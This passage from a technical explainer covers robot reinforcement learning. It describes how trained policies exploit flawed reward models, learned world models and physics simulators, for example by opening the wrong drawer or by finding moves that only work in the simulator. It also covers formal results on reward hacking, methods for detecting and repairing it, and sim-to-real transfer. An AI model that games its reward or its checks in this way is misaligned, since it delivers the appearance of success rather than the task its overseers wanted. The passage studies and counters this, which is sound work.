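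Developers usually check whether a reward model scores successes above failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. In simulation, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone the figure was 54%, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because only about 17% of the failures were of that kind, and successes outscored the rest about 91% of the time:

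$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The success rate rose because training favours anything that scores above the alternatives. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy then produces each possible attempt τ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where r(τ) is the attempt's score. In the simulated drawer task, successes made up 17% of the starting attempts and scored 0.64 on average. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% and scored 0.61, and the remaining 69% scored about 0.18. Treat every attempt as scoring its group's average, and take β = 0.5 for illustration. The exponential factors are then 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become 30% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 47% other failures. In the actual training runs, successes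 rose to about 27% and wrong-drawer failures to about 25%.

The same reasoning provides a check that can be run before training. If wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training should make them more common. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three cube-stacking layouts would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. In that layout, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and the team made seven of them before training.

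The fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, software returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, re-renders the images and gives the new ones to Robometer. This needs no human labels but requires a simulator that can reset individual objects.

### When the simulator is wrong

Increasingly, the simulator is a neural network called a *world model*, which learns from recorded data to predict what will happen next. A policy can then practise inside its predictions. Dharna and colleagues describe an early failure from 2018, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player for the video game Doom inside such a model. The player found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing and made fireballs fade as they began to form, though moving this way has neither effect in the real game.

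Robot training has the same problem. In *WoVR* (2026), a world model predicts a successful grasp when the real attempt fails, so a policy trained on that prediction receives reward for a failed grasp. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes generated videos that look convincing and earn reward but show no evidence of progress on the task. The paper's reward gives no credit when the essential part of the task has failed or cannot be seen. In offline tests, this reduced the number of failed or unclear clips rewarded by mistake.

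A learned simulator that makes accurate short-term predictions can still be a poor training environment. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared nineteen learned simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, by training policies in them and running those policies in a separate physics model. All the simulators that the researchers trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall or stand still. Simulators with lower prediction errors one and eight steps ahead tended to produce worse policies. The study's planned tests did not settle whether any check predicts policy quality, but in a secondary analysis, the researchers ran a known walking policy in each simulator, and the results distinguished the simulators that produced better policies from those that produced worse ones.

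Hand-written physics can also produce a wrong score, sometimes to the robot's disadvantage. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm correctly placed a can in a basket. The can's speed immediately jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s and it flew out, because the physics engine had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall. The benchmark recorded a failure. If this happened during training, the robot would lose the reward even though it had done the task properly.

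Zhou and colleagues separate the two causes by replaying the exact recorded motor commands with one physics setting changed. In one set of 23 failures on the can task, 21 included an ejected object, and 18 of those became successes when the physics engine separated overlapping objects more gently.

### What the theorems say

Since designers keep finding flaws in their rewards, it is natural to ask whether an imperfect reward can ever be safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Let R be the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and P the *proxy* used in training. Write J_R(π) and J_P(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with

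$$J_P(\pi_2) > J_P(\pi_1) \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi_2) < J_R(\pi_1)$$

so that a change from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main theorem assumes, roughly, that all the action probabilities of some available policy can be shifted slightly in any direction and the result will still be an available policy. It also assumes that neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same return. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

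The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum, with the reward for each kind of step multiplied by how often that step occurs. For example, suppose a robot is clearing a table where each cup and each plate is truly worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a cup and 1.1 for a plate. One policy clears 10 cups and 10 plates on average, and another clears 9 cups and 10.95 plates. The true returns are 20 and 19.95, while the proxy returns are 21 and 21.045, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. If the policy can be adjusted freely enough, any difference in the relative weights allows such a reversal. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it preserves the ranking of policies.

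The theorem does not quantify the harm a reversal does, and in this example the loss is only 0.05. It also has an exception for a finite list of policies. In that case, there is always a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses a pair, for instance because it scores two unequal policies the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that the original proof used without stating. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it visits each combination of state and action, the points must not all lie on a single line. The exception could apply to choosing among ten finished controllers, although it doesn't identify which proxy is safe. Training a neural network, whose weights can change by tiny amounts, is closer to the case the main theorem covers.

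*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, which counts a trained policy as reward hacking only if it gets less true reward than a chosen base policy. The result then depends on how true reward is defined. If success with the middle drawer scores 1 and any failure scores 0, Robometer training raised the physical arm's average from 0.108 to 0.175 per attempt. But if a failed attempt that opens the wrong drawer scores −1, the average fell from 0.025 to −0.067. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of failure is before measuring whether training helped.

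*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to learned simulators. Here the reward is correct, but the better of two policies in the world model can be the worse one in reality. On a rich set of policies, such reversals are again unavoidable unless the ranking of all policies is the same in both, or all policies are equally good in one of them. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The guarantee for finite lists has no counterpart for world models.

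The paper does give a limit on how large the disagreement can be. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for a completely wrong one. The model and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, provided that

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

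The left side is the effective planning horizon in steps. For a model with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, the largest possible return is 10, and the formula guarantees an ε of about 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the horizon and the largest return both rise to 100, and ε grows to about 50. For a robot that acts fifty times a second, 100 steps is only two seconds. These values of ε are worst cases, and a particular model may do much better. The theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they apply to a camera-guided arm only by analogy.

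### The price of a trustworthy verdict

If the reward cannot be fully trusted, something else has to check the result. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 *verifiers*, meaning anything that scores a robot's behaviour. It compares the resources each kind needs, and how early and often it can give a score, with how reliably a high score indicates success at the task.

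| Source of the verdict | Cost and timing | What a high score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Expensive and infrequent | The person's judgement, which is closest to what is wanted but can be inconsistent |
| A written rule or formal specification | Cheap once object positions are known | Whether the rule and the measurements represent the task |
| A trained reward model | Cheap, and available for every frame | How well the model handles behaviour unlike its training data |
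| The policy's own signals, such as its confidence | Almost free | How familiar the situation looks to the policy, which is only indirectly related to success |

Wan and colleagues conclude that verdicts are generally less informative about the task when they take fewer resources to produce and come earlier. Written rules are a partial exception in simulation, where every object's exact position is available. A real robot has to estimate those positions from camera images, so the advantage shrinks.

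How accurate a verifier must be depends on its use. Occasional errors tend to average out when the verifier selects among recordings made without it. But when it supplies the training reward, the policy moves towards whatever behaviour the verifier scores too highly, so one rare kind of error can be enough to spoil the result. Wan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured, for robots, how far a verifier's agreement with human judgement diverges from the quality of the policy trained on its rewards. *CriticHack*, which appeared the following month, provides evidence of this divergence.

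### Detecting and repairing exploitation

Before training, a designer can start by recording a task measure that the reward does not use, such as how far each drawer opened. In the drawer experiment, the success rate rose while the robot also learned to open the wrong drawer, so the record should count plausible wrong outcomes separately. The designer then runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by its outcome and compares the average reward for each outcome. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts from video.

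During training, the designer saves the policy at intervals and has a separate set of attempts judged each time by something the policy was not trained on. Wan and colleagues suggest a panel of other verifiers, and a ratio to report:

$$\frac{\text{gain in the panel's score}}{\text{gain in the training reward}}$$

If the training reward rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the panel's score from 0.30 to 0.35, the ratio is 0.25, meaning the panel's score rose only a quarter as much as the reward. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell as the reward rose. But verifiers can miss the same failures. RoboReward's larger model gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so it would not have revealed Robometer's mistake. At least some of the judging should come from people or direct measurement.

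When the reward and the task measure diverge, the recordings usually help to locate the flaw. If the reward matches what happened but the behaviour is unwanted, the flaw is in the reward rule. If the reward does not match what happened, the flaw is in the judge or sensor. If the outcome changes when the designer replays the same commands with more accurate physics, the flaw is in the simulator.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that keeps a faulty reward and learns a correction to add to it. A person compares attempts by the newly trained policy with attempts by a reference policy, which need not be very good. The method leaves the reward unchanged where it agrees with the person. Where they disagree, the method tends to lower the score of the attempt the person judged worse. The policy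 then trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A formula generated the preferences in these experiments, so results with real people may be noisier.

Opryshko and colleagues instead screen experience before the robot learns from it. When a reward differs from what a learned reward model predicts, their program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores worse by the program's current estimates. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot could earn a false bonus by triggering a sensor fault through hard contact at speed. Across three such movement tasks and four grid worlds, the method performed about as well as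 training on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of exploitation, and the extra training makes it slower.

A faulty judge may need another camera, as the 2017 depth problem suggests, or training examples of the right action on the wrong object, as Luo and colleagues recommend. According to *HaWMPO* (2026), WoVR gives errors in a world model less time to build up by starting predictions from selected key frames and updating the model along with the policy.

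In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so training more gently only delayed them. After a repair, the designer has to retrain the policy and judge a new set of attempts. Wan and colleagues warn that an error rate measured on the old policy's attempts may no longer hold, because the retrained robot behaves differently and can encounter verifier mistakes that the old one never did.

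## Training in simulation and moving to the real robot

Even with a sound reward, a robot needs a very large number of attempts to learn to walk. It usually makes these attempts in a physics simulator. *Generate, Track, Improve* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) describes this as the general practice for humanoids.

Training in simulation is faster than training on a real robot. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a small four-legged robot for 1.2 billion simulated steps in about a day, on an ordinary desktop computer with one graphics processor. At 100 commands a second, a single real robot would have needed 139 days of nonstop walking. Simulation also avoids damage to the real robot, which would fall constantly under an untrained policy. A simulator can also provide the exact friction, load and terrain, which a real robot cannot measure directly, and several of the methods below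 depend on this information.

The drawback is the *simulation gap*, the difference between how the simulated robot and the real one respond to the same action. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists friction, motor behaviour, flexing parts and delays among its causes. Kumar and colleagues add soft or crumbling ground, which simulators model poorly.

### One training cycle

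In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained one policy on 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, using one graphics processor. Each copy has its own speed command, ground friction and patch of terrain. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives each copy's joint positions, velocities and surrounding terrain heights, and outputs a target position for every joint. For exploration during training, it instead outputs a bell-shaped distribution of targets, and the software draws one at random.

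After 24 steps, or about half a second, the copies pause. The computer now has 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 recorded steps, each with its reward. It first works out how much better or worse each step turned out than the value function V predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value was 10, the step earned 0.1 and the next situation has a value of 10.2. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.1 + 10.098 − 10 = 0.198, so the step seems slightly better than expected. But the consequences of a bad foothold may appear only later, so the advantage also includes the following steps, with shrinking weights:

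$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum stops at the end of the recorded half-second. Rudin and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so each step counts about 94% as much as the one before. If the robot lands badly on the next step and δ there is −0.6, the first two terms add up to 0.198 − 0.564 = −0.366, so the action that seemed good now has a negative advantage.

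The software also has to distinguish attempts that end in a fall, after which the robot can earn no more reward, from those that end at the 20-second time limit. A robot that reaches the limit was still walking, so Rudin and colleagues credit it with the reward it could have expected to go on earning. This correction raised the total reward by 10 to 20%.

The last part of the cycle changes the policy's weights, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The recorded steps come from the old policy, however, and become a poor guide if the new one differs too much. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, discourages large changes. Let ρ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts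 the weights to maximise the average, over all recorded steps, of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearer endpoint. With the usual ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the result for an advantage of 2 or −2.

| Advantage | ρ | ρA | Clipped | Smaller of the two | Effect on the policy |
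|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Makes the action more likely |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Makes the action less likely |

In the first row, a good action has already become 50% more likely. Raising ρ further leaves the result at 2.4, so this step stops influencing the weights. In the second row, an earlier adjustment has mistakenly made a good action less likely. The unclipped number is the smaller one, so PPO can still correct the mistake. Even with clipping, ρ can go out of range, because all the steps share the same weights and an adjustment for one step can change ρ for another.

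Rudin and colleagues split the 98,304 steps into four parts and go through all four parts five times, changing the weights slightly after each part, for 20 changes in total. They then discard the data and let the copies walk for another half-second. The full training run repeats this cycle 1,500 times in under 20 minutes and covers about 34 days of simulated walking.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without any limit on how much the policy could change, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy, largely because of a very low score on one task.

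Adding more copies helps only up to a point. If the total number of recorded steps stays the same, each copy walks for less time per cycle, and Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when that time fell below about half a second. They also had to start the copies on easy terrain. A copy that walks off its patch moves to a harder one, and a copy that covers less than half the commanded distance moves back to an easier one. The height of the steps in the terrain increases from 5 to 20 cm as the patches get harder.

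### Varied worlds and measured motors

A policy trained in one simulated world may work only with that world's exact friction and weight. *Domain randomisation* varies these properties between copies of the simulation or between attempts, so that the real robot is more likely to fall within the range the policy has handled. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it to train an arm entirely in simulation, and the real arm then pushed objects to a target about as well as the simulated one.

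The ranges depend on the robot and on what its designers expect to go wrong. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, mainly allowed for errors in their model of ANYmal's body. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which describes a humanoid with added limbs, also varies the delay before a command takes effect.

| Robot | Some of the randomised properties |
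|---|---|
| ANYmal (Hwangbo and colleagues) | Mass of each part ±15%; centres of mass ±2 cm |
| ANYmal (Rudin and colleagues) | Friction coefficient 0.5 to 1.25; a push of up to 1 m/s every 10 seconds |
| Unitree A1 (Kumar and colleagues) | Friction coefficient 0.05 to 4.5; load 0 to 6 kg; motor strength ±10% |
| Humanoid with added limbs (*Humanoid SRL*) | Command delay 0 to 20 ms; typical joint-angle error of 2 degrees |

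Widening the ranges too far can make a policy worse, because it then has to suit very different conditions and may become overcautious. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on three humanoid models and tested them in simulation on others. On eight unfamiliar humanoids, the policy stayed up for an average of 52% of the episode with the usual ranges, 75% with doubled ranges and 62% with quadrupled ones. The effect varied widely between robots. Going from doubled to quadrupled ranges raised the figure for one robot from 48% to 100% and cut it for another from 85% to 11%. Doubling is therefore not a general rule, especially since switching to a different robot is a bigger change than moving from a simulated robot to its real counterpart.

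Some simulator errors are better handled by measuring the real robot than by randomising the simulation. ANYmal's joints contain springs, gears and their own control software, and Hwangbo and colleagues could not describe them accurately with equations. They moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes, recorded more than a million samples, and trained a small network to predict each motor's torque from its recent movements. On movements produced by the trained walking policies, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumes an ideal motor that responds instantly.

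Policies trained with the ideal motor, or with a hand-built model that the team had tuned for over a week, made the real robot's legs shake violently, and it fell before completing a step. With the policy trained using the learned motor model, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure.

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adjusts the real robot to match the simulator, rather than the reverse. A low-level controller makes the real joints behave like a simple reference motor, and the simulator uses the same reference. The researchers tested this on an arm, a robot with wheeled legs and a humanoid.

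### Teachers that know the whole simulation

Randomisation makes the task harder to learn, because the right step depends on friction and terrain that the robot cannot observe directly. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that a policy using only ANYmal's body sensors failed to learn rough-terrain walking in a reasonable time. They therefore first trained a *teacher* policy by reward, making the task much easier by giving it the exact shape of the ground and its foot contacts. A *student* policy, the only one that runs on the real robot, then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from a history of joint and motion-sensor readings.

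The student's errors are less likely to compound than with human demonstrations, because the simulated teacher can supply the right action in any situation, including those caused by the student's own mistakes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning*. They train one teacher to walk and another to get up after a fall. Both teachers receive the ground friction, motor settings and body mass as inputs. A single student learns both skills by reducing the squared difference between its action and that of the relevant teacher. It then trains further by reward on rougher terrain.

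The student can match the teacher only if it can infer what the teacher knows from its own sensors. Suppose the teacher takes 10 cm steps on ice and 30 cm steps on concrete, and the two surfaces are equally common. A student that cannot tell them apart gets the smallest squared error by taking 20 cm steps on both, which may be too long for the ice. A history of sensor readings helps the student distinguish the surfaces because a foot that has just slipped moves differently from one that gripped.

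### Adapting with fixed weights

Kumar and colleagues built a separate estimator for this purpose, in a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). In the first stage of training, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the load, motor strength, friction and terrain height. A small network condenses them into eight numbers, z, and the walking policy learns to use z along with the joint readings. In the second stage, another network φ learns to estimate z from the last 50 sensor readings x and actions a, which cover half a second:

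$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50},\dots,x_{t-1},\ a_{t-50},\dots,a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,\hat z_t)$$

This is possible because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the load and the ground. On the real robot, all the weights stay fixed and only the estimate of z changes, about ten times a second. When the robot stepped onto oil-covered plastic, parts of the estimate shifted and the robot regained its rhythm. The estimate did not return to its earlier value while the surface stayed slippery.

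In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training ranges, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 62.4% for a policy that relied on randomisation alone. A policy that received the true z reached 76.2%, so the estimator recovered most of the possible benefit. The real robot crossed the oily patch in 90% of runs and could carry up to its own weight of 12 kg. It managed the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had no camera and had never trained on stairs. It could still fail at sudden drops or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

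The eight numbers have no fixed physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell from them how slippery the robot estimates the floor to be. Kumar and colleagues also tried estimating the physical quantities directly, but the success rate fell to 56.5%. Some later methods nonetheless estimate physical quantities. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, the estimate settles within half a second on a real Unitree Go2, even with one leg completely locked. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) trains an estimator to output the external force on the robot in three directions. An engineer can check this force estimate by hanging a known weight on the robot.

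*LocoFormer* relies on its long memory instead, using several seconds of history where earlier methods used a few hundred milliseconds. It controlled real robots it had not trained on, including the Go2 and two humanoids.

### Three transfers to real machines

In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a running policy for the ANYmal robot in simulation, where it reached 1.58 m/s. On flat ground in a laboratory, the real robot reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above its previous record. A separate policy got the robot back on its feet from nine fallen positions.

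Lee and colleagues tested the robot outdoors in 2020. Their simulator contained only rigid ground, yet with the student policy the robot walked through mud, snow and running water. The policy also controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions at an underground robotics competition without a failure. With a 10 kg load that the team had never simulated, the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm.

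This policy was blind and could detect terrain only by touch. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a terrain map built from cameras or a laser scanner. Such maps are often wrong, because snow can leave them blank and tall grass can look like a solid obstacle. So the team added noise and gaps to the map during training, and the student learned to rely on its body sensors when the map was unreliable. The new policy walked at 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for the blind one. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling and took 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. The team intervened only to reattach one of the robot's shoes and change its batteries.

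Drone racing needed a different approach, because the drone flies close to its physical limits, which leaves little room for caution. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained their drone, Swift, with PPO on 100 simulated copies for 50 minutes, without randomising its dynamics. They then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds and measured how its acceleration and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these errors to the simulation and trained the policy further.

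Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. In a simulated comparison with realistic errors, a policy trained with randomisation could not complete a lap. That result applies to one known track, whereas ANYmal had to cope with unmeasured ground. Swift had not trained to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent, whose position the policy did not receive.

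Current systems combine more skills. Olkin and colleagues' G1 humanoid uses two depth cameras to walk, run, jump onto boxes and climb a 15-step staircase. One network plans the next 1.24 seconds of movement and updates the plan about four times a second. A second network, trained with PPO on 8,192 simulated copies of the robot for about 48 hours, converts the plan into joint commands. The team randomised properties such as the robot's centre of mass, joint friction and camera angles, and trained the planner to tolerate late camera images. Training the planner further by reward raised its success rate at crossing terrain by up to 25 percentage points. Even so, Olkin and colleagues write that humanoids do not yet operate reliably in the real world.

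Companies use the same methods. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the manufacturer Figure shows ten of its humanoids walking with one policy trained entirely in simulation. Figure calls the results repeatable across its fleet but gives no failure counts.

### How the gap shows on hardware

**Jitter and violent motion.** The shaking legs in Hwangbo and colleagues' comparison probably came from delays that the simpler motor models had left out. When a policy's correction to a position error arrives late, the policy overcorrects. *AGILE* (2026) reports a related problem on humanoids, whose policies commanded movements that real motors could not follow. The researchers addressed this with randomisation and extra training terms that restrain the policy. Rudin and colleagues subtract reward for abrupt changes in the policy's commands.

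If the simulation still doesn't match the real robot, engineers can slow the robot down. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot for lifting people whose real joint controller behaved differently from the simulated one, especially at speed, so the researchers replayed the simulated movements at a third of their original speed. They had also fixed the wheelchair in place in the simulator, so the robot learned to lean on it, which would have tipped a real chair. Enlarging the chair's outline in the simulator stopped the robot from touching it.

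**Errors in speed.** *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested one method on seven real humanoids. All of them completed their tasks but followed speed commands less accurately than in simulation. The researchers suspect the gears and play in the joints. In *HuGo* (2026), a G1 had particular trouble with small speed commands. The best policies succeeded almost as often as in simulation, but some others succeeded less often. One remedy is to correct errors at the joints, as Figure does by measuring and adjusting torque about a thousand times a second. Another is to restrict the commands. Rudin and colleagues capped the real ANYmal at 0.6 m/s because errors in its terrain map caused the most trouble at high speed.

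**Overheating.** An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. Designers can reduce heating indirectly by penalising torque in the reward, as Rudin and colleagues and Olkin and colleagues do. Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policy averaged 8.2 newton-metres of torque, compared with 11.7 for the best earlier controller on the same commands, which by the square rule would mean about half the heat. But the test lasted only 30 seconds, and their running policy used the motors' full 40 newton-metres, so a long run still needs temperature measurements.

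Robots often fall in conditions that randomisation did not prepare the policy for. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) tested a legged robot with a 15 kg load and on oil-covered plastic, and its randomised policy failed all five trials in each condition. The researchers then recorded about 30 minutes of real movement for each condition, used the recordings to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and trained the policy further inside that model. After this training, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil.

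Since some falls will still happen, other researchers train the robot to fall more safely. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy that softens the robot's impact and then gets it back on its feet. A teacher policy learned this on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, and a student policy that uses a depth camera then ran on a real G1 humanoid without further training.

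## Learning on the physical robot

Training on a real robot includes all the friction, delay and flexing that a simulator gets wrong, but it is slow. Rudin and colleagues' simulated quadrupeds collected 98,304 steps in half a second of simulated walking. A single arm that acts ten times a second needs 2.7 hours to collect that many steps. Its gears and cables also wear, and after most attempts somebody has to put the objects back and decide whether the attempt succeeded.

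Training on hardware therefore usually starts from demonstrations or a policy that already works some of the time. It also makes far more use of each recorded step than training in simulation usually does.

### Learning from stored experience

PPO, the algorithm behind most of the simulated training described so far, is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from actions the current policy has just chosen. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from actions chosen by an older policy, a different controller or a person. Q-learning, which OBELIX used, is off-policy. Each Q-learning correction needs only a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. That information stays true however much the policy changes, so the software can store it in a *replay buffer* and train on it many times.

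OBELIX had only five actions, so it could compare their table entries. An arm can move by any amount in any direction, so current methods use two networks. The *critic* replaces the table and estimates Q(s, a). The *actor* is the policy, and training adjusts it towards actions with high estimates.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the critic may overrate an action nobody has tried, and the actor then learns to choose it. A common precaution is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate in the target:

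$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j} Q_j(s',a')$$

Here a′ is the action the actor chooses in the next situation s′. If two critics rate an unfamiliar push at 0.9 and 0.4, the target uses the lower value, 0.4. If both critics overrate the push, the error shows up when the robot tries it.

### HIL-SERL: practice with a helper

HIL-SERL uses off-policy learning and lets a person take over the robot. Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu, Jeffrey Wu and Sergey Levine released it as a preprint in 2024, and *Science Robotics* published it in 2025 under the title *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

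To set up the reward, an operator first records camera images, typically about 200 of the finished task and 1,000 of unfinished or failed attempts, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. During practice, the classifier gives a reward of 1 when it recognises success and 0 otherwise. After training the classifier, the operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times by remote control, and the software stores these demonstrations in a separate buffer.

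When the robot starts to practise, the operator watches, takes over if it gets stuck or heads for trouble, and then hands control back. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, while the operator's corrections go into both. Every training batch draws half its steps from each buffer, so the critic regularly trains on examples of success even while nearly all the robot's own attempts fail. This scheme comes from an earlier algorithm called RLPD, which *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) credits with making this kind of on-robot training practical.

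Training treats the operator's corrections as extra experience and values them by the reward they lead to, so the robot does not have to copy them. Suppose the operator takes 8 seconds to insert a part and the robot finds by chance a way that takes 4. With ten actions a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.98 per action, a reward of 1 for inserting the part is discounted to 0.20 over 8 seconds but only to 0.45 over 4 seconds, so training favours the faster way.

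The developers tested the robot 100 times on each task and compared the results with those of an imitation policy trained on a similar amount of human data. Four of the tasks show the range of results.

| Task | Training time | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a memory module into a circuit board | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a cable into clips | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
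| Mounting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Most of the other tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn. On average, the trained robots finished 1.8 times as fast as the imitation policies. These are strong results, but each policy does only one task and needs its own classifier, demonstrations and attentive operator. One person can correct only one robot at a time, so adding robots does not reduce the operator's work per robot.

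### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

RECAP is the method used to train the laundry robot in the first section. Amin and colleagues released it in November 2025, and the conference version followed in July 2026. It trains a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and was pre-trained on many robots and tasks. PPO needs the probability that the policy assigns to a particular movement, which is hard to compute for such a model. RECAP avoids this calculation by turning reward into a label that the policy receives as part of its input.

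Each round has three stages. In the first, the robot works with fixed weights while an expert watches some of the episodes and corrects mistakes. People rate each episode on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combine the ratings into a single label of success or failure. The last step earns 0 if the episode succeeded and the large failure penalty if it failed.

In the second stage, a value function learns to predict the return from the images and the instruction. Dividing by the task's maximum length puts all values between −1 and 0, and the network spreads its prediction over 201 bins in that range. For a task with a limit of 200 seconds and fifty actions a second, one evenly spaced bin covers about 50 steps, or one second. At each recorded moment, the correct bin is the one that matches how the episode actually went on from there. Suppose the network gives a 70% probability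 to −0.2, meaning 40 seconds left, and 30% to −1, meaning failure. The value is then

$$0.7 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.44$$

In the third stage, the software labels each action. It computes the action's advantage over the following 50 steps, as in the half-folded shirt example, and marks the action positive if the advantage exceeds a cut-off. The researchers usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's own experience counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they allowed only about 10%. Expert corrections always count as positive because they are assumed to be good.

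The policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an additional input. In use, the label is always set to positive. By Bayes' rule, this changes the probability of an action a from its share in the data, π₀(a), to

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a)}{P(\text{positive})}$$

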